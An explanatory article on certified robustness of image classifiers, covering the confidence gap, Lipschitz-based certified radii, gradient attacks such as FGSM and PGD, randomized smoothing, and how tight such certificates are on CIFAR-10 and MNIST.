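# The confidence gap as a certificate of robustness, and its trade-off with accuracy and resistance to attack

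## What do the confidence gap, certificates and attacks measure?

The confidence gap of a classifier is the difference between its highest and second-highest output scores for a given input. A small gap means the classifier nearly chose another class. Researchers use the gap to build certificates of robustness. If the scores can change only at a limited rate as the input changes, a large gap guarantees that sufficiently small changes to the input cannot alter the predicted class.

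The demand for such proofs comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly, often invisibly, so that a classifier gets them wrong. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) showed that making them takes little computation. On a preprocessed version of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, a single calculation per image raised one network's error rate to 87.15%, and the network gave its wrong answers an average probability of 96.6%. Papers on defences therefore report a classifier's accuracy on unaltered images, its accuracy under attack and, where possible, the accuracy that a proof guarantees, which don't always rise and fall together.

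### From an image to a label

To a classifier, an image is a list of numbers. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, 3,072 numbers in all, which researchers usually rescale from the range 0–255 to the range 0–1. The network computes from them one raw score per class, called a logit, and the class with the largest logit becomes the predicted label. A formula called softmax converts the logits z into probabilities that add up to one:

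pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K)), where K is the number of classes.

Suppose a network with three classes gives a picture the logits 4.0 for cat, 2.5 for dog and −1.0 for truck. Softmax turns these into probabilities of about 81%, 18% and 0.5%, and the label is "cat". The confidence gap is 4.0 − 2.5 = 1.5, whatever the picture shows. The signed gap is the true class's logit minus the largest other logit, so it depends on what the picture shows. It is also 1.5 for a cat, but 2.5 − 4.0 = −1.5 for a dog and −1.0 − 4.0 = −5.0 for a truck. A negative value means the prediction is wrong. Papers use "logit margin" or "prediction margin" for either quantity, which matters little when the prediction is right because the two are then equal.

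The size of the gap means little by itself. Multiplying all three logits by ten raises the gap to 15 and the probability of "cat" to above 99.999%. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) points out that such rescaling leaves the network's decision on every input unchanged. Judging robustness from the gap also requires knowing how quickly the logits change as the image changes.

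### How large a change counts as small

An attacker who can change an image without limit can replace it with another. Every claim about robustness therefore comes with a perturbation budget ε, which caps the size of the change δ. That size is usually measured with the ℓ2 or ℓ∞ norm. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, common on CIFAR-10, lets the attacker change all the colour values at once, each by up to 8 on the 0–255 scale.

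For an image with d values the two norms obey

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d · ‖δ‖∞.

An attacker makes the largest ℓ2 change that an ℓ∞ budget allows by changing every value by the full amount. A CIFAR-10 image has 3072 values, so an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 (about 0.031) allows an ℓ2 change of up to √3072 × 8/255, or about 1.74. Papers on certificates often use much smaller ℓ2 budgets of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255 (about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42). With an ℓ2 budget of 36/255, an attacker can change one colour value by 36 steps of 1/255, or every value by about 0.65 of a step. Neither this budget nor the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 contains the other, because the ℓ2 budget allows a few large changes that the ℓ∞ budget forbids, while the ℓ∞ budget allows many moderate changes that together far exceed the ℓ2 limit.

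The input margin is the distance from an image to the nearest input that the network classifies differently. A large confidence gap doesn't ensure a large input margin. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) mapped the gap around a CIFAR-10 image for a ResNet-56, an ordinary image network. The gap began at 10.2 and vanished within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07, half of the smallest budget just mentioned. The paper compared this network with a 1-Lipschitz network, which is designed so that its output never changes by more than its input does. The 1-Lipschitz network's gap was much smaller but shrank slowly, and it came with a proof that the label would not change within a distance of about 0.24.

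### How attacks search

An attack looks for an input within the budget that the network gets wrong. Most attacks use the gradient of a loss, as training does, but they change the image to raise the loss instead of changing the network to lower it. The usual loss is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives the true class. It is near zero when p is close to 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0.

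The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, does this in one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

Here x is the image, y its true class and L the loss, and the gradient ∇ₓL gives the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel value. FGSM uses only the sign of each entry, moving every value by exactly ε in the direction that raises the loss. If the loss were linear in the image, this would be the most damaging change within the ℓ∞ limit. The method works because many tiny effects add up. With ε = 8/255 and 3,072 values, the predicted rise in the loss is about 96 times the average size of the slope per value. Random noise of the same size raises the loss far less because its effects mostly cancel.

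Real networks are nonlinear, so the best attack direction at the starting point may not be the best a short distance away. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made it the standard test in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. For an ℓ∞ budget, the loop runs as follows.

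1. Start from the original image or from a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point and move every value by a small step α along its sign.
3. Project the result back into the allowed region: pull any value that has moved more than ε from the original back to that limit, and keep all values between 0 and 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times.

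One pass of PGD is xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y))), where Π is the projection. FGSM is PGD with a single step of size ε from the original image. Testers often run PGD from several random starting points and count the image as misclassified if any run succeeds.

Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, which proved too optimistic as a rule for evaluating defences. PGD with a fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss can miss adversarial inputs that other attacks find, so Croce and Hein built AutoAttack. It combines two self-tuning versions of PGD with two attacks of different kinds. They ran it on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, accuracy under attack was lower than the original paper had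 reported, by more than ten percentage points for 13 models.

### What each accuracy counts

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the network classifies correctly. Accuracy under attack is the share that it still classifies correctly after a particular attack has modified them within a stated budget. This share depends on the attack as well as the network, so 70% under FGSM and 70% under AutoAttack indicate different levels of robustness.

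Certified accuracy is based on certificates, which prove that no change to an image within a given distance, the certified radius, can alter its predicted label. The method discussed here calculates this radius by dividing the confidence gap by a bound on how fast the logits can change. An image counts towards certified accuracy if its predicted label is correct and its certified radius is at least as large as the budget. Correctness is a separate condition because a certificate proves only that a prediction is stable. Brau and colleagues note that when a model is confidently wrong about an input, a certificate can prove that it stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood.

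The signed gap ties the two kinds of test together. A network is robust on an image at a given budget if the signed gap stays above zero at every point within that budget. An attack hunts for a point where it doesn't. A certificate establishes a floor under the gap across the whole region and checks that the floor is positive. True robust accuracy, the share of images on which the network really is robust, lies between the two results:

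certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

If a valid certificate covers the full perturbation budget for an image, no adversarial input exists within that budget, and the image survives every attack. If an attack within the budget succeeds, the image isn't robust and no valid certificate can cover it. But an attack can fail because it searched badly, and a certificate can fall short because its bound was too cautious, so neither failure shows whether the image is robust. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) warns that a single failed attack is no evidence of robustness; one reason is gradient masking, in which the model's gradients mislead the attack. *LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) notes that computing the true robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard, which makes it infeasible for large networks. Researchers therefore rely on certified accuracy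 as a lower bound and accuracy under attack as an upper bound.

Accuracy under attack and certified accuracy are sometimes close. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists a CIFAR-10 network, trained with a method called SABR, that has a clean accuracy of 79.5%. At an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, its accuracy is 65.8% under attack and 62.6% with a certificate, so its true robust accuracy lies within a range of about three points. The range can also be very wide. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports that adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs modified by an attack, often produces networks that resist attacks well but are hard to certify.

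Certified accuracy is guaranteed not to exceed accuracy under attack only when both use the same norm and budget. In the same table from Lai and colleagues, their own network, BRONet-L, has 70.6% certified accuracy but 21.0% accuracy under attack. These figures are consistent because the certificate covers an ℓ2 budget of 36/255, while the attack had an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, which allows ℓ2 changes up to about twelve times as large. The certificate therefore doesn't cover most of the changes the attack could make.

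Attack results can also be misread if the reader doesn't know which images were counted. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) computes accuracy under attack over all test inputs, but follows the path of the attack only for inputs that the network classified correctly before the attack. Both choices are sensible because they serve different purposes. The paper's retrained models had clean accuracies of 84% to 92%, so they misclassified 8% to 16% of the inputs before any attack. Accuracy under attack counts those inputs as failures, whereas an attack success rate usually leaves them out.

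A network's accuracy under attack can fall even as attacks overturn a smaller share of the images it classifies correctly. In *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization*, Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues (2023) trained networks with a loss that rewards a larger certified radius for each image, up to a cap. On CIFAR-10, raising the cap from 0.2 to 0.5 cut accuracy under the PGD attack from 72.31% to 64.79%, but clean accuracy fell further, from 74.82% to 66.79%. Of the images each network classified correctly without an attack, PGD overturned about 3.4% with the lower cap and 3.0% with the higher one.

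### The puzzle

For a fixed limit on how fast the logits can change, a larger gap gives a larger certified radius. But in experiments by Fazlyab and colleagues on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, training a network to have larger gaps made it worse on at least one of the other measures.

| Cap on the rewarded radius | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
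| 1.6 | 97.33% | 90.16% | 59.33% |
| 2.0 | 96.42% | 88.19% | 61.64% |
| 2.2 | 95.98% | 87.15% | 61.98% |
| 2.5 | 95.40% | 85.76% | 61.41% |

As the cap rose from 1.6 to 2.2, certified accuracy rose by 2.65 points, while clean accuracy fell by 1.35 and accuracy under PGD by 3.01. This time the drop in clean accuracy explains only part of the drop under PGD, because PGD's success rate on correctly classified digits also rose, from about 7.4% to 9.2%. At a cap of 2.5, certified accuracy had begun to fall too. Each row is a single training run with the same random seed, and the loss rewarded the certified radius, not the raw gap, so the small differences are weak evidence. The steady decline in the two middle columns is more convincing.

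Other networks show a similar trade-off between clean accuracy and certificates at large budgets. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports that a 1-Lipschitz network called AOL Large certifies 49.0% of CIFAR-10 images at an ℓ2 budget of 108/255, more than the paper's own model, but has a clean accuracy of only 71.6%. BRONet-L certifies 42.5% at that budget with a clean accuracy of 81.6%. The trade-off doesn't always appear, though. In *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026), adding a penalty on the rate of change slightly raised clean accuracy on MNIST but lowered it on CIFAR-10.

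Lower clean accuracy might just be a side effect of caution. The fall in accuracy under PGD is more surprising, because the larger gap was supposed to make the network resistant to small changes. Robustness is proven for more images than before, yet an actual attack succeeds more often.

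## Why does the gap between the top two logits give a guarantee?

A predicted label changes only when another class's logit overtakes the largest one. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, derived a distance within which this can't happen. For ℓ2 changes, the certified radius is

r = gap / (√2 · L),

where L is the network's Lipschitz constant, the most its output can change per unit of change in its input. (In the attack formulas above, L stood for the loss.)

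### The proof

Write F(x) for the list of logits that the network gives an image x, and δ for the change to the image. The network has Lipschitz constant L if, for every x and every δ,

‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖₂ ≤ L · ‖δ‖₂.

The exact constant is the smallest number for which this holds. The proof also works with any larger number, so an upper bound is enough.

1. Let a be the predicted class and b any other class. The lead of a over b is Fₐ(x) − F_b(x). It is at least as large as the confidence gap, because b is at best the runner-up.
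2. Suppose the change δ moves a's logit by u and b's logit by v. The new lead is the old lead plus u − v, so the lead shrinks by at most |u − v|.
3. For any two numbers, (u − v)² + (u + v)² = 2(u² + v²). Since (u + v)² can't be negative, |u − v| ≤ √2 · √(u² + v²).
4. The numbers u and v are two entries in the list F(x + δ) − F(x). Therefore √(u² + v²) is at most the ℓ2 norm of the whole list, which is at most L · ‖δ‖₂.
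5. The new lead is therefore at least gap − √2 · L · ‖δ‖₂. This is positive whenever ‖δ‖₂ is smaller than gap / (√2 · L). The same holds for every other class b, so a still has the largest logit.

The argument covers each rival logit separately, so it still holds if the runner-up changes as the image changes. Tsuzuku and colleagues instead treat the largest rival logit as a single quantity, which requires an extra lemma and leads to the same result. Two logits may tie at exactly the certified radius, so the guarantee covers only changes smaller than that radius.

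The factor √2 arises because the bound limits the combined movement of the two logits. An input change of size ‖δ‖₂ moves the logit vector by at most L · ‖δ‖₂. If all of that movement lowers the leading logit, the gap shrinks by L · ‖δ‖₂. The gap shrinks more if the movement is split evenly, because the leading logit then falls by L · ‖δ‖₂/√2 and the rival rises by the same amount, for a total of √2 · L · ‖δ‖₂. A cruder proof would let each logit move by the full L · ‖δ‖₂ and would give a radius of gap / (2L), which is about 29% shorter.

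Suppose a network with Lipschitz constant L = 1 gives an image the logits 5.0, 3.6 and 1.0. The gap between the top two is 1.4, so the certified radius is 1.4/√2, or about 0.99. At that distance, the worst possible change lowers the first logit by 0.7 and raises the second by 0.7, so both reach 4.3. The third logit starts 4.0 below the first and can't equal it at any distance less than about 2.83.

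The same argument would work with probabilities in place of logits, since softmax keeps the classes in the same order, but the radius would be shorter. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan prove in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) that softmax has a Lipschitz constant of exactly ½, so a network with L = 1 followed by softmax has a constant of at most ½. In the example, the top two probabilities are 79.1% and 19.5%, and their difference of 0.596 gives a radius of only 0.84. Two probabilities can differ by at most 1, so this method could not certify a distance beyond about 1.41, however large the gap between the logits. Tsuzuku and colleagues therefore leave softmax out of the calculation.

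### Why the gap needs a bound on L

Rescaling the logits changes neither the decisions nor the radius. Multiplying the logits in the example by ten raises the gap from 1.4 to 14, but it also makes every change in the logits ten times as large, so L rises from 1 to 10. The radius is still 14/(√2 · 10) ≈ 0.99.

If the logits are the original ones but L is 20, the radius falls to 1.4/(√2 · 20), or about 0.05, which is one twentieth of the radius when L = 1. Both networks have the same three logits, so the gap gives a guarantee only when combined with a bound on L.

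Brau and colleagues compared two networks, one of them a ResNet-56 that lost its gap of 10.2 within a distance of about 0.07, an average fall of roughly 146 per unit of distance. The other was a 1-Lipschitz network, in which the gap can fall by at most √2, or about 1.41, per unit, so it could certify its radius of about 0.24 with a gap of only 0.34, a thirtieth of the ResNet-56's.

The comparison also limits any certificate for the ResNet-56, because a valid L for that network must be at least about 103. A smaller L would certify a distance at which the label is known to change.

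Most ordinary networks have a finite Lipschitz constant, but its value isn't known from training. The simplest bound is the product of the individual layers' constants, which is valid but often far too cautious. Alternatively, the network can be built from layers whose constants are at most 1, so that their product is also at most 1. Brau and colleagues note that attention, the central operation in transformer models, is an important exception because it has no finite Lipschitz constant. To apply the formula to a network with standard attention layers, one must either modify the attention or use a bound that holds only near the image in question.

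### Bounding each pair of classes

Using √2 · L for every pair of classes gives a weaker guarantee than necessary when two logits tend to rise and fall together. For example, the logits for "cat" and "dog" may both respond to fur, and a change that shifts both equally doesn't affect the gap between them.

Tsuzuku and colleagues' second formula takes advantage of this. In many networks the last layer calculates each logit as a weighted sum of features, Fᵢ(x) = wᵢ · h(x) + cᵢ. Here h(x) is the output of all the earlier layers, wᵢ is the list of weights for class i, and cᵢ is a constant. The lead of the predicted class a over class i can change only through (wₐ − wᵢ) · h(x). If L_sub is a Lipschitz constant for the earlier layers, this lead can't shrink faster than L_sub · ‖wₐ − wᵢ‖₂ per unit of distance. The certified radius is therefore

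r = the smallest value, over all classes i ≠ a, of (Fₐ(x) − Fᵢ(x)) / (L_sub · ‖wₐ − wᵢ‖₂).

People usually get L for the whole network by multiplying L_sub by the Lipschitz constant of the last layer. The pairwise radius is then at least as large as the first one, because ‖wₐ − wᵢ‖₂ is at most √2 times the last layer's constant.

The certified radius can be much larger when each pair of classes has its own rate. With the logits 5.0, 3.6 and 1.0 again, and with L_sub and the last layer's constant both equal to 1, the first formula gives a radius of 0.99. Suppose the first class's weights are at a distance of 0.4 from the second class's and 1.2 from the third's. Then the second class can't catch up under a perturbation smaller than 1.4/0.4 = 3.5, and the third can't under one smaller than 4.0/1.2 ≈ 3.33. The third class therefore sets the certified radius, at 3.33. The gap between the top two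 logits isn't enough to determine the radius in this case, so one has to check every rival class.

### Bounds that hold near one image

Both formulas use rates that must hold for every possible image. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) had already given a local version that needs a bound only near the image in question, and presented it as the first formal robustness guarantee specific to an individual input.

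Choose a distance R and consider all the points within R of the image x. For each rival class j, let Sⱼ(R) be the steepest slope of the lead Fₐ − Fⱼ anywhere in that region. Along a straight line from x to x + δ, the lead can't fall by more than Sⱼ(R) times the length of the line, provided the line stays inside the region. Class j therefore can't overtake a within a distance of (Fₐ(x) − Fⱼ(x)) / Sⱼ(R). Nothing is known about slopes outside the region, so the guarantee can't extend beyond R either. The certified radius for this choice of R is

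the smaller of R and the smallest value, over all j ≠ a, of (Fₐ(x) − Fⱼ(x)) / Sⱼ(R).

Any choice of R gives a valid certificate, so one can try several and keep the best. Suppose the logits are 5.0, 3.6 and 1.0, and the slope of every lead is at most 1 within a distance of 0.5, at most 1.2 within 1.0 and at most 2.8 within 2.0.

| Distance R | Steepest slope | Gap ÷ slope | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
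| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.40 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.17 | 1.00 |
| 2.0 | 2.8 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The middle region gives the best result of the three. The smallest has gentle slopes, but its size limits the result, and the largest includes a steep area that weakens the bound.

Hein and Andriushchenko prefer local bounds because an ideal classifier's logits would stay almost constant over large regions and change sharply where one class gives way to another. These sharp transitions determine the global Lipschitz constant, even for images far from them, but a local bound can ignore transitions outside its region. In their experiments, the local constants were up to eight times smaller than those from global bounds. For a linear classifier, whose slopes are the same everywhere, their formula gives the exact distance to the nearest point where the label changes.

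The steepest slope is hard to find. Hein and Andriushchenko derived bounds for kernel methods, which classify an input by its similarity to training examples, and for networks with one hidden layer. They wrote that the work increases rapidly with more layers. Their theorem also requires smooth logits, so they replaced ReLU, a common operation that sets negative values to zero, with a smooth approximation. Global bounds are cruder, but after L is calculated, each new image needs only one ordinary run of the network and a division.

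### Other ways of measuring the change

The ℓ2 proof extends to any ℓp norm, (|δ₁|ᵖ + |δ₂|ᵖ + …)^(1/p), with p at least 1. As p grows, this approaches the ℓ∞ norm. Only the inequality for |u − v| needs replacing. The difference u − v is what remains when one multiplies the changes in the logits by 1 for class a, −1 for class b and 0 for every other class, and adds the results. Hölder's inequality limits such a sum to the ℓp norm of the changes times the ℓq norm of the multipliers, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The multipliers 1 and −1 have an ℓq norm of (1 + 1)^(1/q) = 2^(1/q). Luo and colleagues and Brau and colleagues both give the resulting radius:

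r = gap / (2^(1/q) · Lₚ) = gap / (2^(1 − 1/p) · Lₚ).

The factor is 1 for ℓ1, √2 for ℓ2 and 2 for ℓ∞, because each norm limits the combined movement of the two logits differently. Under the ℓ1 norm, moving one logit leaves less movement for the other, so an attacker gains nothing by splitting the movement between them. Under the ℓ∞ norm, both logits can move by the full amount at once.

The constant Lₚ must use the same norm for the image and for the logits. A network that is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ2 may have a far larger constant in ℓ∞, so using L = 1 in the ℓ∞ formula could produce a false certificate. The safe way to reuse the ℓ2 result is to convert the ℓ∞ budget ε into the largest ℓ2 change it allows, √d · ε. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Li et al., 2019) uses this conversion to certify an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 on CIFAR-10, which requires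 an ℓ2 radius of about 0.435. By the same conversion, the radius of 0.99 in the example would cover an ℓ∞ budget of about 4.6/255.

### Certificates for wrong predictions

These proofs show that the class with the largest logit keeps it under any small enough change to the image, whether or not that class is the true one. If the image with logits 5.0, 3.6 and 1.0 really belongs to the second class, the signed gap is −1.4, but the certified radius is still 0.99, so no smaller change to the image can correct the mistake.

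An extreme case is a network that gives every image the same logits. Its Lipschitz constant is zero, so no change to an image can alter the predicted label. On CIFAR-10, where the ten classes are equally common, it would be right 10% of the time.

Tsuzuku and colleagues' version of the formula uses the signed gap, so a wrong prediction gets no radius. This is convenient on a test set, but it requires the true labels, which are unavailable in deployment. Brau and colleagues observe that certifying correctness would require the model to have access to the truth when it makes the prediction, which no current method comes close to providing.

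### A gap between transformed probabilities

Randomized smoothing obtains a certificate without any bound on the original network's Lipschitz constant. It builds a new classifier from the old one by adding random noise to the image, with a Gaussian distribution of standard deviation σ for every pixel value. The new classifier's label is the class that the original network most often gives to the noisy copies. Let p_A be the probability of that class under the noise and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the new classifier keeps its label for every ℓ2 change smaller than

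r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. It is 0 for p = 0.5, about 1.28 for p = 0.9 and about 2.33 for p = 0.99, and it grows without limit as p approaches 1. With σ = 0.5, probabilities of 0.90 and 0.08 give a radius of about 0.67, while 0.99 and 0.01 give 1.16.

Salman and colleagues' proof shows that this is the same kind of certificate as before. Moving the image shifts the cloud of noisy copies, but when the shift is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds largely overlap. A class's probability therefore can't change abruptly, even if the original network's output does. They prove that for each class i, Φ⁻¹(pᵢ) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of ℓ2 distance. The lead of Φ⁻¹(p_A) over Φ⁻¹(p_B) can therefore shrink by at most 2/σ per unit, and dividing the lead by that rate gives the radius. The factor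 is 2 instead of √2 because the proof limits each transformed probability separately, which allows one to fall by the full amount while the other rises by as much.

The transformation by Φ⁻¹ matters most when the classifier is nearly certain, because it lets the radius grow without limit. Salman and colleagues also bounded the rate of change of the untransformed probabilities, but the difference between two probabilities can't exceed 1, so the resulting radius never exceeds about 0.63σ. *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) later halved that bound on the rate, which doubles the limit to about 1.25σ. Cohen and colleagues showed that the radius computed with Φ⁻¹ is the largest provable from σ and the two probabilities alone. For any larger change, some original network with the same probabilities would lead to a different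 label.

Smoothing works with networks of any size because the proof assumes nothing about the original network. Cohen and colleagues used it on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and certified 49% of test images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, with a clean accuracy of 67%. The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, and the original network may remain as fragile as before.

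No one can calculate p_A and p_B exactly for a neural network, so in practice one classifies thousands of noisy copies of the input and uses a cautious lower estimate for p_A and a cautious upper estimate for p_B. The certificate then has a small chance of being wrong, often set at 0.1%. Many papers estimate only p_A and replace p_B with 1 − p_A, its largest possible value. This simplifies the statistics but gives no certificate when p_A is below one half, even if every other class is far behind. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) shows that some earlier work took too little care when estimating both probabilities. Dividing the permitted chance of error between just two estimates can understate the real risk, because the sampling itself determines which class looks like the runner-up.

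## How close is the guarantee to the true distance, and can it be wrong?

A valid certified radius never exceeds the input margin, but it can be far shorter. If the computed bound on the Lipschitz constant L is smaller than the network's true constant, the radius can exceed the margin, which makes the certificate false.

### Where the distance is lost

Tsuzuku and colleagues split the shortfall into three steps:

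gap / L_computed ≤ gap / L_global ≤ gap / L_local ≤ input margin.

L_computed is the bound used in the certificate, L_global is the network's exact Lipschitz constant, and L_local is the steepest rate of change near the image. Each bounds how fast the lead of one class over another can change, so the factor √2 is already included. The last inequality requires the region used to define L_local to extend at least as far as the radius that L_local gives.

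They estimated the loss at each step for a small image network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers, trained once in the ordinary way and once with Lipschitz-margin training, which rewards a large gap relative to L. A ratio of 1 would mean nothing is lost.

| Source of the loss | Ordinary network | After Lipschitz-margin training |
|---|---|---|
| Computed bound instead of the exact global constant | 39.9 | 1.42 |
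| Global constant instead of the local one | 1.13 | 1.02 |
| Local constant instead of the distance an attack found | 1.82 | 1.15 |

For the ordinary network, the three ratios multiply to about 82, and the computed bound accounts for nearly all of that. The median certified radius was 0.012, while the attack typically needed a change of 0.97. After Lipschitz-margin training, the median certified radius was 1.02, and the change the attack needed was typically only 1.72 times the certified radius.

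These figures date from 2018 and are rough. To estimate L_local, Tsuzuku and colleagues added random noise with a typical length of about 1 to the image, measured the slope there, and kept the steepest of 100 such slopes. They used the largest local value as L_global. They estimated the input margin with DeepFool, an attack that looks for a nearby decision boundary.

Sampling can miss the steepest point, so both constants may be too low. If the real global constant was higher than the estimate, the computed bound was less than 39.9 times too large. The last ratio, 1.82, could be too low or too high. Underestimating L_local lowers it by making gap / L_local too large, possibly larger than the input margin itself. DeepFool can raise it, because the adversarial input it finds may not be the nearest one. For a third network, trained adversarially, the same ratio was above 2.4.

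Later work compared certificates with attacks directly, without sampled slopes. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) certified an MNIST network's predictions as robust on 95.74% of test digits at an ℓ2 budget of 0.3. Their attacks showed that the true share was at most 1.72 points higher. For their CIFAR-10 network, the certificate covered 46.12% of images at a budget of 0.141. Attacks in Murray's (2026) *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* showed that at least 33.4% weren't robust. The remaining 20.5% were undecided, a much larger share than on MNIST. Murray takes this as a sign that the global bound is loose on CIFAR-10.

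### Why multiplying the layers' constants overshoots

For a layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix M, the Lipschitz constant is the spectral norm of M, the largest factor by which M can stretch a vector. The usual bound on the whole network's Lipschitz constant is the product of these norms. The network can reach that bound only if each layer maps the direction it stretches most onto the direction the next layer stretches most.

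Suppose the first layer triples only the horizontal part of a vector and the second triples only the vertical part. Each layer has a norm of 3, so the bound, which is the product of the norms, is 9, but the two layers together never stretch a vector by more than a factor of 3. The error also compounds with depth. If each of ten layers inflates the bound by a factor of 1.5, the bound is about 58 times too large.

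Computing the network's exact constant would avoid the product, but Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021), in *Pay attention to your loss*, point out that this is NP-hard. An improvement that takes less computation uses the fact that a ReLU neuron outputs zero when its input is negative. If the input stays negative for every allowed change to an image, the neuron can't pass any change on. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds*, calculate a range for every neuron's input over the whole neighbourhood of the image. Before computing the norms, they delete each neuron that stays off by removing its row from the matrix before it and its column from the matrix after it. Removing rows or columns can't increase a spectral norm, so the new product is never larger than the global one.

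In the two-layer example, suppose a ReLU sits between the layers and the vertical neuron is off throughout the neighbourhood. The remaining part of the first layer has norm 3 and that of the second has norm 1, so the bound falls from 9 to 3, which is exact.

When Huang and colleagues applied the local bound to a CIFAR-10 network already trained with a global bound, certified accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 36/255 rose only from 51.3% to 51.8%. When they also used the local bound during training, it reached 54.3%. Clean accuracy rose from 65.7% to 70.7%, and accuracy under PGD rose from 60.8% to 64.8%. Their training method also gave each neuron an upper limit, so that it could be constant at the top of its range as well as the bottom, and encouraged more neurons to be constant.

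The drawback is that each image needs its own bound, unless the global bound already certifies the image or PGD has already changed its label. In this network, only 13.8% of the test images needed their own bound.

### When the certificate equals the distance

With two classes, a network can use a single score f(x) that is positive for one class and negative for the other. If f is 1-Lipschitz, |f(x)| is a certified radius, because the score must reach zero before the label changes. The radius is exact if f is a signed distance function, meaning that |f(x)| is the distance from x to the decision boundary.

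Suppose the boundary is a circle of radius 1 around the origin, and f(x) = ‖x‖₂ − 1. The point (3, 4) is at distance 5 from the origin, so f = 4, which is exactly its distance from the circle. The gradient there is (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1 and points directly away from the boundary. The step −f(x) · ∇f(x) therefore leads to (0.6, 0.8), the nearest point on the circle, which an attacker can find with only one gradient. The function f/2 has the same boundary and is also 1-Lipschitz, but it certifies a distance of only 2 at (3, 4) because its slope is ½.

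Béthune and colleagues proved that, among all 1-Lipschitz classifiers with the highest possible accuracy, the signed distance function of the best boundary gives the largest certificates, which equal the true distance to that boundary. No one can construct this function, because the best boundary depends on the unknown distribution of the data.

A network can still come close to being a signed distance function for its own boundary. A smooth function with a slope of exactly 1 everywhere must be linear, apart from an added constant, so a useful network must have kinks. In *Robust-by-Design Classification via Unitary-Gradient Neural Networks*, Brau, Rossolini and colleagues (2023) built networks in which the lead of any class over any other has slope 1 almost everywhere. The gap is then a certified radius without the factor √2. It may still be smaller than the true distance, because the lead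 can start to rise again at a kink.

A test on CIFAR-10 compared the certified radius with the distance to the nearest adversarial input found by a computationally intensive search. On normalised inputs, the radius averaged 96% of that distance, compared with 26% to 52% for three other 1-Lipschitz networks. The search can only overestimate the true distance, so the certificates were at least this tight. A second test used raw inputs and required the search to keep every pixel value within its valid range, which can push the nearest adversarial input further away. There the radius averaged about 70% of the distance found, compared with 34% to 58% for the other networks.

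The new design had tighter certificates but lower clean accuracy, at most 72.7% on normalised inputs compared with 79.0% for the best of the other networks. Enlarging the images to 256 × 256 pixels, which suits the design, raised its accuracy to as much as 78.5%.

### Certificates that are too long

If a program reports L = 0.5 for a network whose real Lipschitz constant is 1, every certified radius is twice as large as the proof allows. Power iteration, a common way to compute the spectral norm of a matrix M, also gives underestimates. It starts with a random vector v, repeatedly replaces v with MᵀMv rescaled to length 1, and returns how much M stretches the final v. The repeated steps turn v towards the direction that M stretches most, but the result is always the stretch of one particular vector, so it approaches the spectral norm from below.

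For the matrix that triples the horizontal part of a vector and leaves the vertical part unchanged, a diagonal starting vector gives successive estimates of 2.236, 2.984 and 2.9998, while the true norm is 3. An exactly vertical starting vector would give 1 at every step, but a random starting vector is almost never exactly vertical.

The error can become serious if a network is trained against a poor estimate. Huang and colleagues trained one using only two iterations from a new random start each time. Its accuracy was 76.7% on clean inputs and 69.0% under PGD, but its certified accuracy was 0.5% when they evaluated it with iterations run to convergence. With ten iterations in training, certified accuracy was 51.6%. For one layer of a similar network, convergence took 137 iterations on average.

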